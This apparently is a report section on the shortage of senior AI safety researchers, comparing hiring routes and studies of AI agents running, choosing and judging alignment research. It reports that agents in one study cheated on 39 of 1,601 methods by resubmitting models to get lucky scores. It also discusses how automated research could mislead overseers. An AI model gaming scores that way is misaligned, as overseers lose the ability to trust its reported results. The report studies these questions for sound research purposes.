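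### Speed, money and senior time

The firms in the consultancy trial charged between $45 and $350 an hour, though two did the trial for free. At those rates, one consultant working full time for six months would cost about $47,000 to $364,000. A six-month place on the Anthropic Residency costs $175,000 to $250,000 in pay alone.

| Route | How soon work can start | Who pays | Demand on senior researchers |
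|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Soon after a short trial, if the firm has capacity | The client, by the hour | One to set the direction for a team |
| Anthropic Residency | After selection and some self-study | Anthropic | Regular one-to-one mentoring |
| Part-time security fellowship | Within a four-month programme | The programme's funder | Advice to small teams |
| Secondment | When the home employer agrees | The institute, the employer or both | Induction, then little if the person is senior |
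| Academic grant | After the funder's review | The funder | Little supervision, but some of a grantmaker's time |

Consultancies are probably the quickest way to get a well-defined set of experiments done. Directing a team of four consultants might take a senior researcher five hours a week, while mentoring four residents for three hours each would take 12.

The residents could still be the better choice in the long run. When the contract ends, the consultants move to another client and take much of what they have learned with them. A resident who stays in the field may be supervising others within a year or two, which would be worth far more than the time the mentor spent. Anthropic could show how often this happens by reporting, two years after each round, how many residents still work on AI safety and how many people they supervise.

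## Can AI systems do the work that lacks people?

AI safety is short of people who can work without supervision, so AI systems would help most if they could do what senior researchers do. That work includes choosing and running experiments, judging the results and taking responsibility for the decisions that follow. By late 2026, AI systems were very good at running experiments with an automatic score and choosing the next one. They were poor at judging research without such a score, and people still had to take responsibility for the decisions.

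### Carrying out experiments

AI agents scored only 30 to 40 per cent on the unlearning task in the 2025 consultancy trial. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave a similar task to newer agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models that anyone can download. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

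Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU (an AI chip). A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks (standard tests), and all five agents could see the score before trying again. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. The program also rejected any method that made the small model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

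The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and improved the model's behaviour. A researcher would normally try to fix that on a second attempt. But running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, at the $4 an hour each that Chen and colleagues report and not counting the GPUs, while one researcher's eight hours cost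 $1,200.

The agents did not seem to need a research lead either. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs with a researcher's idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. For failures that already have good benchmarks, AI can therefore do much of the work of an Iterator, the type of researcher employers wanted most in 2024.

Giving this work to AI systems also creates a lot to check. The agents proposed 1,601 methods and cheated on 39 of them, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance. A person spending half an hour on each method would need 20 weeks to read them all. Chen and colleagues had other AI systems read the code and look for cheating, which worked well here, but these agents made little effort to hide what they did.

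Most jobs contain tasks that are harder to score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments for a given problem. The eight problems included selecting data for training a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second AI system wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. The second system was the same in every run, so differences in programming skill could not affect the comparison.

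Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts had the same AI programmer and the same limit of 40 hours on one GPU. At least two of them tried each problem, and the best attempt set the standard for the models.

Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score, the model would need about 17. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. Because there were only eight problems, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage could be slight or large. The comparison favoured the experts in one respect, because the model's figure is an average over several runs while the human figure comes from the best attempt.

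The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months. Newer models reach an expert's result much sooner, but their progress beyond it has been slower.

The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The test therefore doesn't show how a model compares with a senior researcher who has AI help, which an employer would want to know before leaving a research lead's post empty.

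### Judging research

Someone has to decide which projects deserve money and computing power, and whether to believe their results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of this work, choosing between two proposals for safety research.

An AI system wrote 135 proposals in answer to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that a scheming model might invent. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt confident had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores supported that preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched that preference 60 per cent of the time, where guessing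 would give 50 per cent.

Even Fable 5's result could be luck. If all 19 models had guessed, there would be a roughly 40 per cent chance that at least one scored 60 per cent or more. But Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent with more reasoning effort, which is some evidence of real ability. None of the other 18 models did clearly better than chance.

The human figure also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before their discussions. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong objected that the researchers could talk to each other and change their minds, but the models could not. The reply accepted this but argued that giving models more time to reason was a more principled way to let them reconsider. In the tests, only Fable 5 consistently benefited from the extra time.

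Some of the models' mistakes look correctable. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the original question, even though they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, though they could test this on only 18 pairs.

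In November 2026, METR gave models a more open-ended task, designing new evaluations of AI systems, for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's researchers marked the results. They considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff may be unusually demanding, but they design evaluations for a living, and they are so short of colleagues that they had good reason to want a useful one.

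METR (2026) had noticed a related weakness in June when it tested Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

### Why the results differ

AI systems did well in the two studies where a computer could score the work, and badly in the two that relied on human opinion.

| Study | What people supplied | What decided success |
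|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The failure and the benchmarks | Benchmark scores |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | The problem and the scoring program | Scores on hidden test data |
| Baig and colleagues | Two finished proposals | Agreement with researchers |
| Kinniment and colleagues | A request for a new evaluation | The opinion of METR's staff |

Automatic scoring helps AI systems in two ways. Developers can use the scores to train a system with reinforcement learning on thousands of similar tasks, which is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right. Then, during a task, the system can try an idea, see how well it worked and try another.

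The first two studies also gave the AI systems a problem to solve. The forum post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* compares choosing a problem to picking which mountain to climb, and choosing experiments to deciding how to climb it. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

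*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions quite well but did much worse on the specific approaches. However, a proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 may still have been a good one.

*TASTE* has the same difficulty, because a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Its results show that models can't yet stand in for those ten researchers, but not that the models have worse judgement. Carrying out both proposals in some of the pairs would be a better test, though people would still have to decide which one taught them more.

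Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that score well, and people refine the best ones. The choice of benchmarks matters a great deal, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not carry over to others. METR's result suggests that AI can't yet take over choosing and building benchmarks. If so, people who can design good evaluations will become more valuable as experiments become easier to run.

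### Taking responsibility for decisions

Suppose an AI system reports that a new model is safe to release. The manager who approves the release has to decide whether the tests covered the right dangers, and she is accountable if they did not. Reading a clear report takes less time than running the tests, but she still needs to know enough to find the report's mistakes.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that neither people nor AI systems would notice some of these mistakes. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check, so automated research on them could look convincing and still contain serious errors. A company would then be confident in an unsafe model, even if no AI system had tried to deceive the company. The argument is theoretical, but the low agreement among the researchers in *TASTE* shows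 how hard this kind of work is to check.

AI can also give the person in charge more to do. Suppose a team used to write three reports a month, and its senior researcher had time to review four properly. With AI, the team writes twelve. She can review a third of them properly, skim them all, or let another AI system choose which ones she sees. Maintainers of open-source software face the same choice when AI tools send them more reports of flaws. An AI reviewer would catch many ordinary mistakes, but it might overlook the same kinds of mistakes as the system that wrote the reports.

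### What happens to junior posts

AI tools help senior engineers much more than juniors, according to the hiring managers and research leads MATS interviewed in late 2025. Experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written badly designed code and tell it what to change. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Some teams at frontier labs said how they work had "completely changed" in three years.

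The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work. They thought they would want more people with research taste and strategic judgement who could direct AI systems and deal well with other people. The results since then support the first prediction. The second looks less certain because *TasteVal* suggests AI can already do one part of what employers call research taste.

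If employers stop hiring juniors, it is unclear where future seniors will learn. In the earlier supervision model, each senior supervised three juniors, and the number of seniors grew from 100 to 538 in five years. If AI led employers to halve the number of junior posts, there would be only 201 seniors after the same period. Each employer could save money by cutting junior posts and hiring seniors whom others had trained, but this can't work if they all do it.

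One reply is that juniors will learn faster. If an experiment that used to take a junior researcher two weeks took two days, she could run about 125 a year instead of 25, and check her guesses five times as often. If this halved the time needed to become a senior, it would exactly offset the lost posts, and the model would again reach 538. But she gets this practice only if she makes the guesses herself. The juniors MATS heard about, who accepted whatever the AI produced, would learn much less. A supervisor could ask for a written prediction before each experiment, much as Chen and colleagues made their agents describe each method before seeing its score.

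Experienced people could also enter directly from other fields, as the Anthropic Residency encourages. But in the model, a field with no junior posts would have to recruit 50 seniors from outside in the first year and 192 in the fifth to keep growing at the same rate. Other fields may not have enough senior people to spare for long, because they are automating junior work too. In cybersecurity, junior roles are already growing far more slowly than senior ones.

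Funders could instead pay for junior posts as training, even when an AI system could do the work more cheaply. This makes sense for a funder that cares about the whole field and doesn't mind which organisation eventually employs the person. But training would, on balance, take more of senior staff's time than fellowships do now, because a fellow's experiments would save a mentor little work if AI could do them overnight.

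AI may learn to judge research before the shortage of senior researchers becomes serious. If the trend in *TasteVal* spreads to every kind of judgement, training senior researchers would be less urgent. But all but one of the models in *TASTE* did no better than chance, and senior researchers take years to train, so it would be risky to stop training them based on a forecast.

### Does safety work gain as much as AI development?

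Safety researchers have to keep up with companies that also use AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research.

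Safety work may gain less from AI because more of it is hard to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that alignment, their own field, may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one GPU. More serious failures may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, and observing them reliably could take many long runs.

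Organisations outside the labs have a further disadvantage. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have stronger models than the public does and run them with far more computing power.

AI systems should help some safety work as much as they help development. Reducing jailbreaks is about as easy to measure as improving a model's programming ability, and one of Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that the methods can work on large models. In about 60 hours, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 raised an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, to an alignment score of 65 per cent. The released version scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full training. But the test covered only the ten failures in the study. Development also depends on judgement, for example about which large training run to pay for.

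How much AI speeds up development and safety research depends on how much of each kind of work it can accelerate. Suppose AI makes carrying out experiments ten times faster but does not speed up judgement. A ten-week development project that is 80 per cent execution would then take 2.8 weeks, while a ten-week safety project that is half execution would take 5.5 weeks. With these invented figures, safety researchers would get through nearly twice as much work as before, but the field would still need about twice as many of them to keep up with development.
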